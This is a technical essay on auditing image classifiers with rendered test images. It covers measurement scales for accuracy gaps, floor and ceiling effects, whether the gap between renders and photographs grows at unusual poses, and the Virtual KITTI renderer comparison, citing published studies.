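In this last case, style and pose don't interact in their effect on the lead, yet the auditor finds that the gap changes by about 5 points. An auditor who reports that pose and rendering errors compound each other therefore has to specify the scale. A real test set probably contains images of all these types, so there is little reason to expect any of the scales to be exactly right.

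### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists had a similar problem with memory tests. If one group of people forgets 10 words out of 50 and another forgets 5, the first group hasn't necessarily lost more of the underlying memory strength. Loftus (1978), in *On Interpretation of Interactions*, pointed out that many interactions disappear when the researcher stretches or compresses the scale without changing the order of the scores. The 5-point gap change above is one of them, since it disappears in probits.

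An auditor can reject a constant gap without choosing a scale if either of two patterns appears. In the first, accuracy rises on photographs and falls on renders, or the reverse. In the second, accuracy is higher on photographs than on renders at one level and lower at the other. Points, ratios and log-odds all preserve the order of accuracies, so switching between them cannot remove either pattern.

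Most audits' results will be less clear-cut. In the earlier invented example, accuracy fell from 80% to 65% on photographs and from 60% to 35% on renders. The drop for renders is also larger in log-odds (1.02 against 0.77), but the two drops could be equal on another scale that stretches the range between 65% and 80%.

Loftus's argument applies to the assumption of a constant gap, but not to the result of the audit. A psychologist uses the share of words recalled as an indirect measure of memory, whereas the share of photographs that a model gets right is often what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can reasonably assume a constant gap in log-odds and then report the predicted drop on real photographs in points.

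The auditor can make a related mistake when fitting a logistic regression, which predicts log-odds, with one term for renders, one for the unusual pose and an interaction term for the combination. Ai and Norton (2003) showed in *Interaction Terms in Logit and Probit Models* that the interaction term's coefficient doesn't measure the interaction in percentage points and can even have the opposite sign. For example, if photographs fall from 90% to 84% and renders from 50% to 40%, renders lose 4 points more than photographs but less in log-odds (0.41 against 0.54). The coefficient's significance test doesn't test the difference in points either. This warning applies to audits, but it doesn't tell the auditor which scale keeps the gap constant.

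### When parallel trends holds on every scale

Economists would like to avoid choosing a scale, since parallel trends in wages doesn't imply parallel trends in the logarithm of wages. Roth and colleagues note that often there is no obvious reason for the assumption to hold on the scale a researcher has picked. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show that parallel trends holds for every transformation that keeps outcomes in the same order if and only if the share of units below any given value changes by the same amount in both groups.

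They show that this is possible in essentially three situations. The two groups may have the same distribution of outcomes in each period, as in a randomized experiment. Each group's distribution may stay the same over time. Or the population may be a mixture of units for which the groups are comparable and units for which nothing changes over time.

These conditions are demanding when an auditor records a continuous score for each image, such as the model's confidence in the right label. Either photographs and renders must have the same distribution of scores at each pose, or pose must have no effect on either distribution, or each image must be like one of the two halves in the example for points. An image whose score is lowered by both its pose and its rendering fits neither half.

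Roth and Sant'Anna show that if parallel trends holds for an outcome that is either 0 or 1, such as a right-or-wrong score, it holds for every transformation of that outcome. Their theorem is about transforming each unit's score before averaging, which only replaces 0 and 1 with another pair of numbers and so shifts and stretches the average. It doesn't cover log-odds, because an auditor who computes log-odds transforms the average itself. A gap can be constant in both points and log-odds if there is no gap or no drop. Otherwise this happens only by coincidence, as when accuracy falls from 70% to 60% on photographs and from 40% to 30% on renders.

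Their test for sensitivity to scale is more useful. They applied it to US states that raised their minimum wage, using other states to predict what the distribution of wages would have been in 2015 without the increase. When they started from 2007, the prediction included impossible negative numbers of workers at wages between about $5 and $7 an hour, so parallel trends can't hold on every scale (p < 0.001). When they started from 2010, they could not reject the hypothesis that parallel trends holds on every scale (p = 0.29).

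An auditor could apply the same test to confidence scores. If 5% of the photographs at the usual pose have a confidence between 80% and 90%, and the share of renders in that range falls by 8 points at the unusual pose, the implied share of photographs at the unusual pose is −3%, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna warn that passing the test proves little.

An auditor can't count on small changes in pose to show which scale is right. If accuracy starts at 50% on renders and 90% on photographs, and a slight tilt lowers accuracy on renders to 48%, a constant gap in points predicts 88% on photographs and a constant gap in log-odds predicts 89.3%. Few audits have enough photographs to tell these apart. If accuracy on renders falls to 20%, the predictions are 60% and 69.2%.

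### Matching images by rank

Changes-in-changes, a method that Athey and Imbens (2006) proposed in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences Models*, avoids the choice of scale by using ranks. As Roth and Sant'Anna explain, it assumes that the relation between the two groups' quantiles stays the same over time. (A quantile is the value below which a given share of a group lies.)

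In an audit, the method would use the lead of the right label. In the running example, the model gets 60% of the renders wrong at the unusual pose. The auditor finds the lead that 60% of the renders are below at the usual pose, say 2 units. A lead of 2 at the usual pose would then be the threshold for failure at the unusual pose. If the same threshold holds for photographs, the model will fail at the unusual pose on those with a lead below 2 at the usual pose. If these are 17% of the photographs, the predicted accuracy is 83%.

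If all the leads are positive, squaring them or taking their logarithm would move the cutoff but leave the same photographs below it, so the prediction wouldn't change. But the method still needs an assumption much like a constant gap. For example, if a hole in the mesh comes into view only at the unusual pose, renders with a lead of 2 fail there while photographs with the same lead don't, and the prediction is too low.

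The method also helps little if the auditor recorded only whether each answer was right. All correct images then share one rank, and the auditor can't tell which photographs are close to failure. Athey and Imbens give upper and lower limits for such cases. In the example, the limits on accuracy for photographs would be 0% and 90%.

### Evidence from comparisons of many models

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trained models on one set of images, tested them on new images from the same source and on images from a different one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. Converting both accuracies to probits brought the points much closer to a straight line, and log-odds worked similarly well. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a set collected later by much the same procedure, the line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). Models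 of different designs and sizes, and at different stages of training, generally fell on the same line.

In one comparison that used only renders, they trained 39 models to estimate the pose of household objects, then changed the lighting and textures. The linear trend had an R² of 0.975. None of the pairs with a linear trend compared photographs with renders.

Later work makes the case for probits look weaker. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two straight segments in ordinary percentages fit the ImageNet models almost as well as a line in probits (R² was 0.997, a difference of 0.0004), and suggested that the good probit fit might be a coincidence. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that models' accuracies on different subpopulations of a dataset lie along a crescent-shaped curve. Training methods designed to handle differences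 between subpopulations produced the same shape.

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* when training data were noisy and contained irrelevant features. Shortcuts can have the same effect, and a stress test is most useful for models that may have learned one.

Comparisons across models also show a looser relation between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renders. *PUG* reports correlations between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on renders that range from −0.10 for texture changes to 0.61 for camera roll, none statistically significant. The p-values imply that each correlation covers only about nine models, so it would have had to reach about 0.67 to be significant.

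*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) compared rankings, which don't depend on the scale. The rank correlation with its main rendered test set was 0.60 for ImageNet and 0.83 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs with difficult viewpoints and backgrounds.

A perfect line across models would still not establish a constant gap across factor levels. At each pose, the line has the form

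probit accuracy on renders = a + b × probit accuracy on photographs.

Suppose b is 1 at both poses, but a is −1.28 at the usual pose and −1.60 at the unusual one. Every model lies exactly on the line for each pose, so R² is 1 at both. A model whose accuracy on photographs falls from 90% at the usual pose to 84.8% at the unusual one falls from 50% to about 28% on renders, a drop of about 22 points instead of 5. Miller and colleagues varied the models and kept the pair of test sets fixed, but an auditor usually keeps the model fixed and varies the pose. Even if both poses share one line, the gap stays constant only if b is 1 or accuracy on photographs doesn't change.

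### Floor and ceiling effects

A model with accuracy near zero can lose only a few more points. The results in *PUG* show that such floor effects are common on renders. Each figure for a rendered factor is the average over its levels.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Object size | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.0% | 52.9% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 52.2% | 46.4% | 34.6% | 8.9% |
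| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.1% | 35.7% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| ViT-Base | 84.3% | 37.5% | 33.0% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million training images | 62.9% | 41.7% | 40.1% | 24.4% | 5.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 2 billion training images | 66.6% | 44.0% | 42.2% | 26.0% | 3.3% |

Accuracy on the lighting factor ranges from 3.3% to 19.1%, for models that score between 62.9% and 85.8% on ImageNet. If the lighting were made harder, ViT-Base could lose at most 4 more points and Swin 19, so Swin could appear more fragile only because it started higher. The lighting tests also use an opera house as the scene, while the tests of camera angle and size use a plain salt flat, so the light may not be the main cause of the low scores.

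The most extreme case is BLIP, a vision-language model. It scored between 0.4% and 0.9% on every factor, so it is the most stable model in the study when measured in points.

The *PUG* paper uses per-class results to try to rule out rendering as the explanation for failures. ResNet-101 recognized at least one image in all but three of the 151 classes, and the paper infers that the changes in factors probably caused the failures in the other 148. Like the mesh check by Galella and colleagues, this doesn't rule out a gap that grows when the factor changes. Accuracy was below 10% in about 30 classes, too low for a further drop to show, and it was 100% throughout for soccer balls, which would hide any loss of confidence.

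When scores are near the floor, which of two models looks more robust can depend on the scale. Leinberger rendered objects in Unreal Engine 5 from five camera positions, with 160 images at each. He tested DINOv2-L, a large model trained without labels, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

| Model | Front view | View from above | Drop in points | Share of accuracy kept | Drop in log-odds |
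|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 43.8% | 18.1% | 25.6 | 41% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.6% | 1.9% | 16.7 | 10% | 2.5 |

DINOv2-L loses more accuracy in points, but ResNet-50 loses more as a share of its accuracy and in log-odds. By Leinberger's figures, DINOv2-L loses 59% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 90%, which does not match his description of the two models as equally vulnerable to this view in proportional terms.

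Log-odds don't solve the problem, because they magnify sampling error when accuracy is near zero. ResNet-50 recognized only 3 of the 160 objects from above. If it had recognized one fewer, its log-odds would have fallen by 0.41, about 16 times as much as DINOv2-L's would have fallen with one fewer correct answer in the front view. With no correct answers, the log-odds would be minus infinity.

Leinberger also scored the same predictions more leniently, accepting any label from the right broad category, such as "beer bottle" for another kind of bottle. Lenient scoring raises accuracy without changing the model or the images, so we can use it to check roughly whether the gap is constant in points, ratios or log-odds.

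| Change, for DINOv2-L | Scoring | Accuracy | Drop in points | Share kept | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front view to view from above | exact label | 43.8% → 18.1% | 25.6 | 41% | 1.26 |
| Front view to view from above | broad category | 59.7% → 25.5% | 34.2 | 43% | 1.47 |
| Original material to glass | exact label | 43.8% → 22.5% | 21.3 | 51% | 0.99 |
| Original material to glass | broad category | 59.7% → 34.9% | 24.8 | 58% | 1.02 |

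The two scoring rules agree best in ratios for the view from above and in log-odds for glass. With 160 images per level, some of this difference is chance, but the results give no reason to prefer one scale for every factor.

Ceiling effects hide drops when accuracy is near 100%. Leclerc and colleagues made an unmatched comparison of renders and ImageNet photographs, in which ResNet-18 recognized every render of the baseball and the lemon.

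| Class | Renders | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |
| Lemon | 100% | 76% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |

The table also shows that classes can start at very different accuracies. The rendered baseball starts at 100%, and a change in pose that halves the correct label's lead over the nearest wrong label would leave accuracy there, whether that lead was large or small. Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy depends less on orientation for symmetric objects such as baseballs and tennis balls. Symmetry is the natural explanation, but the 100% ceiling on accuracy may also contribute.

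Scores are higher on renders than on photographs for baseballs, but lower for bowls. This reversal is one of Loftus's two patterns, so no change of scale can make the gap between renders and photographs the same for every class. An auditor who has photographed only baseballs can't use the gap for baseballs to correct the score for bowls.

### What an auditor should report

The most useful results to publish are the accuracy at every level and the number of images used to compute it, for renders and for any matching photographs. A reader can then compute the drop on any scale, which a single robustness score doesn't allow. Saving the model's scores for each image would also let readers match images by rank.

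The auditor should state the scale on which the gap is assumed to be constant and justify that choice, preferably before seeing the results. Otherwise, the auditor can pick the scale that gives the most striking answer. Any limit on how much the gap may change, such as one based on Rambachan and Roth's method, must also be defined on a particular scale.

When there is little reason to prefer one scale, the auditor can predict the real accuracy on several scales and check which claims hold on all of them. In the running example, the predicted accuracy on photographs falls on every scale in the table, but the claim that it falls by at least 5 points fails in log-odds, where the drop is 4.3 points. When comparing two models, the auditor should report whether their ranking is the same on every scale. The ranking of DINOv2-L and ResNet-50 changes with the scale.

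Levels near 0% or 100% need a warning because a small drop there is not evidence of robustness. Choosing less extreme levels, or objects that are neither trivial nor impossible for the model, partly avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to those objects.

Photographs of the tested level can help decide between scales when their predictions are far enough apart. If the usual-pose accuracy of 90% is known precisely, about 350 photographs of the unusual pose would usually be enough to tell 80% (a constant gap in points) from 85.7% (a constant gap in log-odds). Telling log-odds from probits would take about 12,000 photographs, but their predictions differ by less than a point, so either scale will do for most audits.

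## Whether the gap grows at unusual poses

When a tester tips a rendered chair onto its back, the image shows the chair from an angle that is rare in photographs. It also shows the underside of the mesh, which may have holes or smeared texture. Either can lower the network's accuracy, but only the unfamiliar angle would also lower it on photographs. Accuracy drops of around 30 points are common in tests of unusual poses on rendered images, and researchers disagree about how much of such a drop is due to the 3D model and how much to the network.

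### The physical check of 3DB

The most direct evidence comes from 3DB, a testing framework by Leclerc and colleagues. The user sets a search policy for choosing which combinations of properties to render, and the program logs each scene's settings and the network's answer. Orientation has a smaller effect on symmetric objects, which suggests that turning an object in the renderer does little harm by itself, although a ball has no hard-to-scan underside that turning could expose.

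For their physical check, Leclerc and colleagues furnished a studio and built a 3D copy of it. They reproduced the room's shape and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a high-resolution panorama. They used objects from the YCB collection and others that they bought and scanned. They found each object's five correctly classified and five misclassified scenes by searching realistic positions and orientations. A phone app laid a translucent copy of each render over the live camera picture so the photographer could move the real object until the two lined up.

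ResNet-18's results on renders and photographs agreed in 85% of cases, though less often for metallic objects. By design, ResNet-18 classified half the renders correctly, so agreement would have been 50% if its results on the photographs had been unrelated to its results on the renders.

This is still not an estimate of the gap change. Let u be the share of photographs that the network gets right when it was right on the render, and v the share it gets right when it was wrong on the render. Accuracy on photographs at pose f is then

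P(f) = u × R(f) + v × (1 − R(f)).

With equal numbers of correct and incorrect renders, 85% agreement means (u + 1 − v)/2 = 0.85, so u − v = 0.7. If u and v are the same at every pose, the drop in accuracy on photographs is 0.7 times the drop on renders. A fall of 30 points on renders would correspond to 21 on photographs, so the gap would change by 9 points. Even if a render predicts its photograph equally well at every pose, the gap isn't constant unless the prediction is perfect.

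But we have no particular reason to expect u and v to stay the same. Suppose a tester has 20 objects with ten scenes each, and half of the 200 scenes show usual poses. The network is right on 80 of the 100 renders in usual poses and 20 of the 100 in unusual ones. Its results on the photographs differ from its results on the renders in 30 scenes, which gives 85% agreement. The drop in accuracy on the photographs depends on which 30 scenes those are.

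| The 30 disagreements | Photographs right, usual pose | Photographs right, unusual pose | Real drop | Gap change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many in each direction at each pose | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 points | 0 points |
| 30 failed renders in unusual poses succeed as photographs | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 15 failed renders in usual poses succeed, 15 successful renders in unusual poses fail | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 90 points | −30 points |

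Leclerc and colleagues report agreement by object, and separately for correct and incorrect renders, but not by pose. Their choice of scenes also fixes accuracy on renders at 50% for every object, so the ten scenes can't be used to measure how far accuracy falls between poses. Because they had to rebuild each scene in a room, they searched only realistic poses, which probably leaves out some of the views where a mesh looks worst.

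### Random poses and misclassified photographs

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, searched a much wider range of poses. They bought about 100 3D models, kept the best 30 (mostly vehicles), and rendered them on a plain background with the ModernGL renderer. For each render, they drew a random rotation and position within the camera's view. Inception-v3, a network with 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet, classified only 3.09% of the renders correctly for the median object.

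That figure reflects distance as well as rotation, since many random positions put the object far from the camera or very close to it. In a narrower test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one angle at random. The network then failed in 69% to 83% of cases, depending on the axis, which gives a conserved-prediction rate of 17% to 31%.

To check the quality of the renders, they tested Inception-v3 on 36 ordinary views per object. It was right 83.2% of the time, slightly more often than on ImageNet. For 17 additional objects, they also found internet photographs of the same product and rendered it in the same pose against the same background. The network's top answer was the same for the photograph and the render in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.4%).

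The high score at ordinary views offers limited reassurance, because Alcorn and colleagues used those views to decide which 3D models to keep. A model can pass because its maker took the most care over the sides people usually see. Selecting on ordinary views keeps the gap small at the reference condition but does not limit it at other poses, so it can even increase the change in the gap between them.

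As a further check, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 internet photographs of objects in unusual poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each object, and rendered their own 3D models to match. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders when the photograph looked unlike ImageNet images, compared with about 55% when it looked ordinary.

These photographs show that networks fail on real objects in strange poses. But if the gap grows at unusual poses, the typical sign would be a photograph that the network gets right and a matching render that it gets wrong. A collection of misclassified photographs can't contain such pairs. The 98.3% is also hard to interpret because the network failed on about 97% of random renders, so it might have failed on nearly all of the matching renders whatever the photographs showed.

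Unfamiliar rendering style seems unlikely to explain all of the failures. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on misclassified renders of the 30 objects along with ImageNet, its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects rendered in the same style, its error rate was still 89.2%. The network had already been trained on many renders, but it may have only memorized the 30 objects.

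### Rotations that expose no new surface

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects, including a forklift, a park bench and a cannon. They turned each object around three axes in steps of 2°, against two natural backgrounds and a gray one. Accuracy averaged 29.5 points lower at rotations of more than 10° than at smaller ones. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, lost 14.5 points and the worst lost 45.5.

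All the networks did worst at 90°, and this result alone doesn't show whether the network or the mesh is weak. Unfamiliar views could explain it, but a quarter turn can also point the underside of an object straight at the camera, while a half turn often shows a familiar side upside down.

Abbas and Deny also rotated the objects in the image plane, like a clock hand, while keeping the background upright. The same side of the mesh faces the camera at every angle, so a hole underneath never comes into view. For most networks, accuracy was only slightly better than with the other rotations. Hidden mesh faults therefore can't explain most of the drop in these networks' accuracy, unless the in-plane images had their own problems, such as a truck standing on its bumper in an upright street.

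The strongest networks are an exception, because they performed noticeably better under in-plane rotation. Training for the Noisy Student networks included rotated images, which may be the whole reason. But mesh faults could account for a larger share of the remaining drop in networks like these, so an auditor of a current model can't assume that the result for weaker networks applies.

The gap could also grow because a network handles an odd pose or a rendered look but not both, and in-plane rotation doesn't rule this out. The closest evidence comes from Abbas and Deny, who combined rotation with a reduction in size. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each change alone. If the rendered look combined with pose in the same way, the ratio of accuracy on renders to accuracy on photographs would be the same at every pose. Renders would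 then understate the drop in percentage points whenever accuracy on them was lower than on photographs. We can only guess whether the rendered look behaves like size, because every image in the experiment was a render.

### Whether people still recognize the renders

A render can fail an audit because it no longer shows what the object is. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 24 people, five image classifiers and seven vision-language models. They rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and rotated, and offered two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering checkerboard. Everyone then saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took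 two seconds on average.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

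With enough time, people's accuracy did not drop when the object was rotated. The rotated renders therefore had enough information to tell the object from a plausible alternative, so the meshes were not broken beyond recognition. The task was easier than naming an object unaided, though, because people had already glimpsed the pictures once and could look again after reading the options, such as "stretcher" and "matchstick" for a rotated stretcher.

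Human accuracy can't show that artifacts are harmless to networks. Ollikka and colleagues found that the classifiers tended to fail on the same images as each other, while people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds failed on different ones. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' shared weakness for misleading details, but artifacts that affect only networks would produce the same pattern.

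The two Gemini models lost less than three points, so at least some models can handle whatever artifacts the rotated renders contain. Because all the models in the table have now been superseded, their individual scores are of little use to an auditor today.

Ollikka and colleagues also argue that if two views show the same object without a background, only rotation can cause a difference between them. This is true of the drop in accuracy on rendered images, but rotation can affect how closely the mesh resembles the real object as well as how well the network recognizes it. To check separately whether synthetic images affect accuracy, they turned the objects by up to 10° and found that the five classifiers were between 91.1% and 100% accurate. Like the ordinary views used by Alcorn and colleagues, these images put an upper limit on the gap near the upright pose but don't measure it at the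 poses in dispute.

The size of the classifiers' drop also depends on how the images were chosen. EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified 45 of the 96 rotated renders and correctly classified 51. The five classifiers scored 54.2% on the renders it had misclassified and 80.0% on the rest. Ollikka and colleagues cite a figure showing that EfficientNet fails on only 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups by that rate gives 0.145 × 54.2 + 0.855 × 80.0, or about 76%, which would make the drop roughly 23 points instead of 32.5.

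### The drop on photographs

Some of the drop persists on photographs, but it is often smaller there. Abbas and Deny used CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around household objects. On frames from ten categories, their networks scored 5.2 points lower on average than on the same categories in ImageNetV2, where objects mostly appear in ordinary views. Four networks trained on very large datasets scored nearly the same on both.

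Subtracting 5.2 points from 29.5 doesn't give a fair estimate of how much the gap changes, because the objects differ and someone walking around a chair doesn't turn it over. The result would be about 24 points, or most of the rendered drop. Abbas and Deny suggest that the videos may miss many of the unusual views in their renders.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison by sorting views in the same way for renders and photographs. They called a view unstable if a small camera movement greatly changed the network's internal description of the image. They divided unstable views into accidental ones, such as a painting seen edge-on, and other uncommon ones. The renders were of household products from the ABO collection, and the photographs came from CO3D.

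| View | CLIP on renders | CLIP on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Uncommon | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Accidental | 0.8% | 48.4% |

CLIP's accuracy fell by 17.8 points on renders and 10.1 points on photographs from stable to uncommon views. It kept 56% of its accuracy on renders and 87% on photographs, and its log-odds fell by 0.84 on renders and 0.53 on photographs. The drop is larger on renders on all three scales, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the difference. Poor scanning doesn't explain it either, because artists made the ABO models by hand.

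Differences between the two collections might explain this result. ABO has 103 categories that partly overlap, while CO3D has 50 distinct ones, and the real surroundings in CO3D can help a network guess the object. The unusual views in CO3D also include blurred and partly hidden objects, unlike those in ABO. The table is consistent with a gap that grows at unusual poses, but it would look much the same if the gap were constant and the photographed views were milder.

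Newer models still have trouble with viewpoint. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), a fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy fell steeply on renders from difficult viewpoints. Replacing the given view with a more typical one made accuracy much steadier. It also improved results on CO3D frames where the model had given the right label a low probability. This makes it more plausible that viewpoint affects accuracy on photographs, but frames chosen for low confidence can't show how large the effect is.

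In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), segmentation scores for models including DINOv3 and SigLIP2 fell steadily as the viewing angle moved away from the reference. Most of the loss came early, with the largest drops between 15° and 30°. *Lie Routing Vision Language Models for View-Robust 3D Understanding* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that multimodal models can give inconsistent answers about the same object from different camera positions. Frey's landscape test and Leinberger's views from above also show large losses on renders. Newer models therefore still have this problem, but none of these results separates the network's share of the loss from the renderer's.

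### Matched grids of renders and photographs

An auditor could separate the two with a dataset that covers the same viewpoints in both photographs and renderings. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal and colleagues, 2019) introduced MPI3D, which comes close. It contains over a million photographs of physical objects and has two simulated counterparts. Seven factors vary independently in the photographs, including shape, color, size and position.

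Researchers have mainly used MPI3D to study whether a network learns to represent each factor separately. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports that its method scored 0.958 out of 1 on this when trained and tested on the photographs, but 0.557 when trained on photographs and tested on simulated images. Because each score covers the whole dataset, we can't tell from them whether this large gap depends on viewpoint.

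A tester could use the same images to answer that question. They could train a network to name the object's shape from photographs, then compare its accuracy at each viewpoint on held-out photographs and on the matching simulated images. This would measure how the gap changes with viewpoint without requiring new photographs. But simple shapes are easy to model accurately, so the tester would learn more about the renderer and about compounding than about badly scanned undersides.

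For everyday objects, someone would have to take the photographs. The tester should choose the poses before seeing any results, then render and photograph the same objects in each pose. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) already compares performance on pairs of real and synthetic pictures, for the task of finding rocks in lunar terrain. An audit of pose would average the signed differences separately for each pose, so that errors in opposite directions can cancel.

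The agreement rate in 3DB's physical check suggests roughly how many objects are needed. If photograph and render disagree 15% of the time at each pose, and the disagreements at the two poses are unrelated, the standard error of the gap change for n objects is about √(0.30/n). With 115 objects, or 230 photographs, the 95% interval would be about 10 points either side of the estimate, which is enough to tell whether most of a 30-point drop is real. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 460 objects.

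The study should include both rotations in the plane of the image and rotations that expose the object's underside. The tester can produce the in-plane rotations by turning the whole photographs and renders on a computer. If the gap stays constant for in-plane rotations but grows when the underside appears, better meshes should fix most of the bias. If it grows by the same amount in both cases, the more likely cause is that the network performs poorly on unusual poses in a rendered style, and repairing the meshes would help much less.

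## Whether lighting and weather effects survive a change of renderer

An auditor can photograph a real chair upside down but can't add real rain to a street already filmed in sunshine, so tests of weather and lighting often have photographs only at the reference condition. The driving dataset Virtual KITTI allows a partial check without new photographs, because its two versions show the same streets, cars and camera paths through different renderers. Fog is far worse than any other condition in both versions, but the effect of ordinary changes in light differs between them.

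### Five driving videos cloned in a game engine

KITTI is a standard collection of videos and sensor readings from a car driving around Karlsruhe in Germany, mostly in sunshine. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) rebuilt five of its videos in the game engine Unity. The videos show a crowded urban street, a road leading to a busy intersection, an intersection seen from a stationary camera, a forest road with difficult shadows, and a highway. Gaidon and colleagues took the cars' positions and the camera's path from KITTI's sensor data, placed the trees and buildings by hand, and set the sun's direction and strength by comparing shadows and brightness with the real video.

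They then changed one condition at a time: the time of day (morning or sunset), the weather (overcast, foggy or rainy), or the camera angle (turned 15° to one side). The rain was a simple particle effect that did not model how drops on the camera bend light.

The task was to track cars. A detector finds the cars in each frame, and a tracker links the detections into paths. The main score, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is 100% minus the number of errors as a percentage of the cars present. Errors are missed cars, false alarms and cases where the tracker confuses two cars.

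Before changing any conditions, Gaidon and colleagues ran two trackers on the real videos and their clones. DP-MCF averaged 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the clones, while MDP averaged 85.9% and 86.0%. The researchers concluded that similar causes in the two worlds are likely to have similar effects, so they could use the clones to measure how fog or rain affects a tracker with everything else held equal.

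The close match is partly a product of the method, because an automatic search chose tracker settings for each pair of videos that gave high scores on both and a small difference between them. Other measures matched less well. DP-MCF followed 73.9% of the real cars for at least four-fifths of their time in view, but only 63.9% of the rendered ones. Gaidon and colleagues attribute this mainly to inconsistent human labels for half-hidden cars in the real videos. More importantly for an audit, the comparison covers only the reference condition, because there is no real footage of the same traffic in fog.

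### The same streets in a new renderer

*Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) moved the scenes to a newer version of Unity with more realistic materials, lighting and image processing, but left the geometry and trajectories unchanged. It also repeated the tracking experiment on both versions of the dataset with a newer detector and the DP-MCF tracker.

This is the two-renderer check described earlier, except that the real drop T may differ between the versions, along with the rendered drop D and the gap change Δ:

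D₁ − D₂ = (T₁ − T₂) + (Δ₁ − Δ₂).

The two versions gave different drops. If both implement "morning" in the same way and the tracker is the same, T₁ equals T₂. If each renderer's penalty is also constant, both gap changes are zero and the drops would be equal.

| Condition | Change in MOTA, old version | Change in MOTA, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | −6.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Sunset | −7.5 | −2.5 |
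| Overcast | −4.5 | −0.3 |
| Rain | −29.8 | −16.5 |
| Fog | −72.8 | −79.6 |
| Camera turned 15° right | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Camera turned 15° left | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Camera turned 30° right | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| Camera turned 30° left | −3.2 | −2.7 |

The effects of morning and overcast light nearly disappeared in the new version, and the effect of rain fell by almost half. The effects of turning the camera changed by less than 2 points. As a result, turning the camera 30° to the left did more harm than any lighting change in the new version, whereas every lighting change had done more harm than any turn of the camera in the old one.

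The scale of measurement doesn't explain this, because the unaltered clones scored almost the same in both versions (90.1% and 91.2%). The gap between real and cloned videos under the original light doesn't explain it either, because the real videos scored 90.1% and 91.5% with the corresponding settings. Both versions therefore passed the usual test of realism, which is a close match under the original light, but their results differed once the light changed.

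If T₁ and T₂ were equal, the two gap changes for rain would differ by 13.3 points, so at least one version would be off by about 6.7 points or more in its estimate of the effect of rain. For morning light, that error would be at least about 2.8 points. The comparison can't show which version is wrong, and both may be.

(The old figure for rain needs some caution. The same row of results lists a fall of only 6.0 points in the share of cars found, with no rise in false alarms or confusions, which can't add up to a loss of 29.8. The 6.0 is the likelier misprint, because the share of cars that the tracker followed for most of their path fell by 46.7 points.)

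### Different rain or different artifacts

Cabon and colleagues warn that the two versions implement the conditions so differently that the results are difficult to compare. If the sun is slightly higher in one version's sunset, tracking is easier in that version, and it would also be easier in real footage of that sunset. In that case T₁ and T₂ differ, and each renderer could still give the correct effect for its own sunset. This is a serious objection for weather and lighting, but it doesn't apply to the camera, because a 30° turn is the same in any version. If much of the disagreement about light came from implementation, we would expect the small differences seen in the camera rows. But we would also expect them if rendering artifacts depended more on the light than on the viewing direction.

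The tracker settings are another possible cause. Cabon and colleagues tuned them twice, once for the real videos paired with the old clones and once for the same real videos paired with the new clones. The score on the first real video was 86.3% with one set of settings and 89.9% with the other, so the settings alone changed it by 3.6 points.

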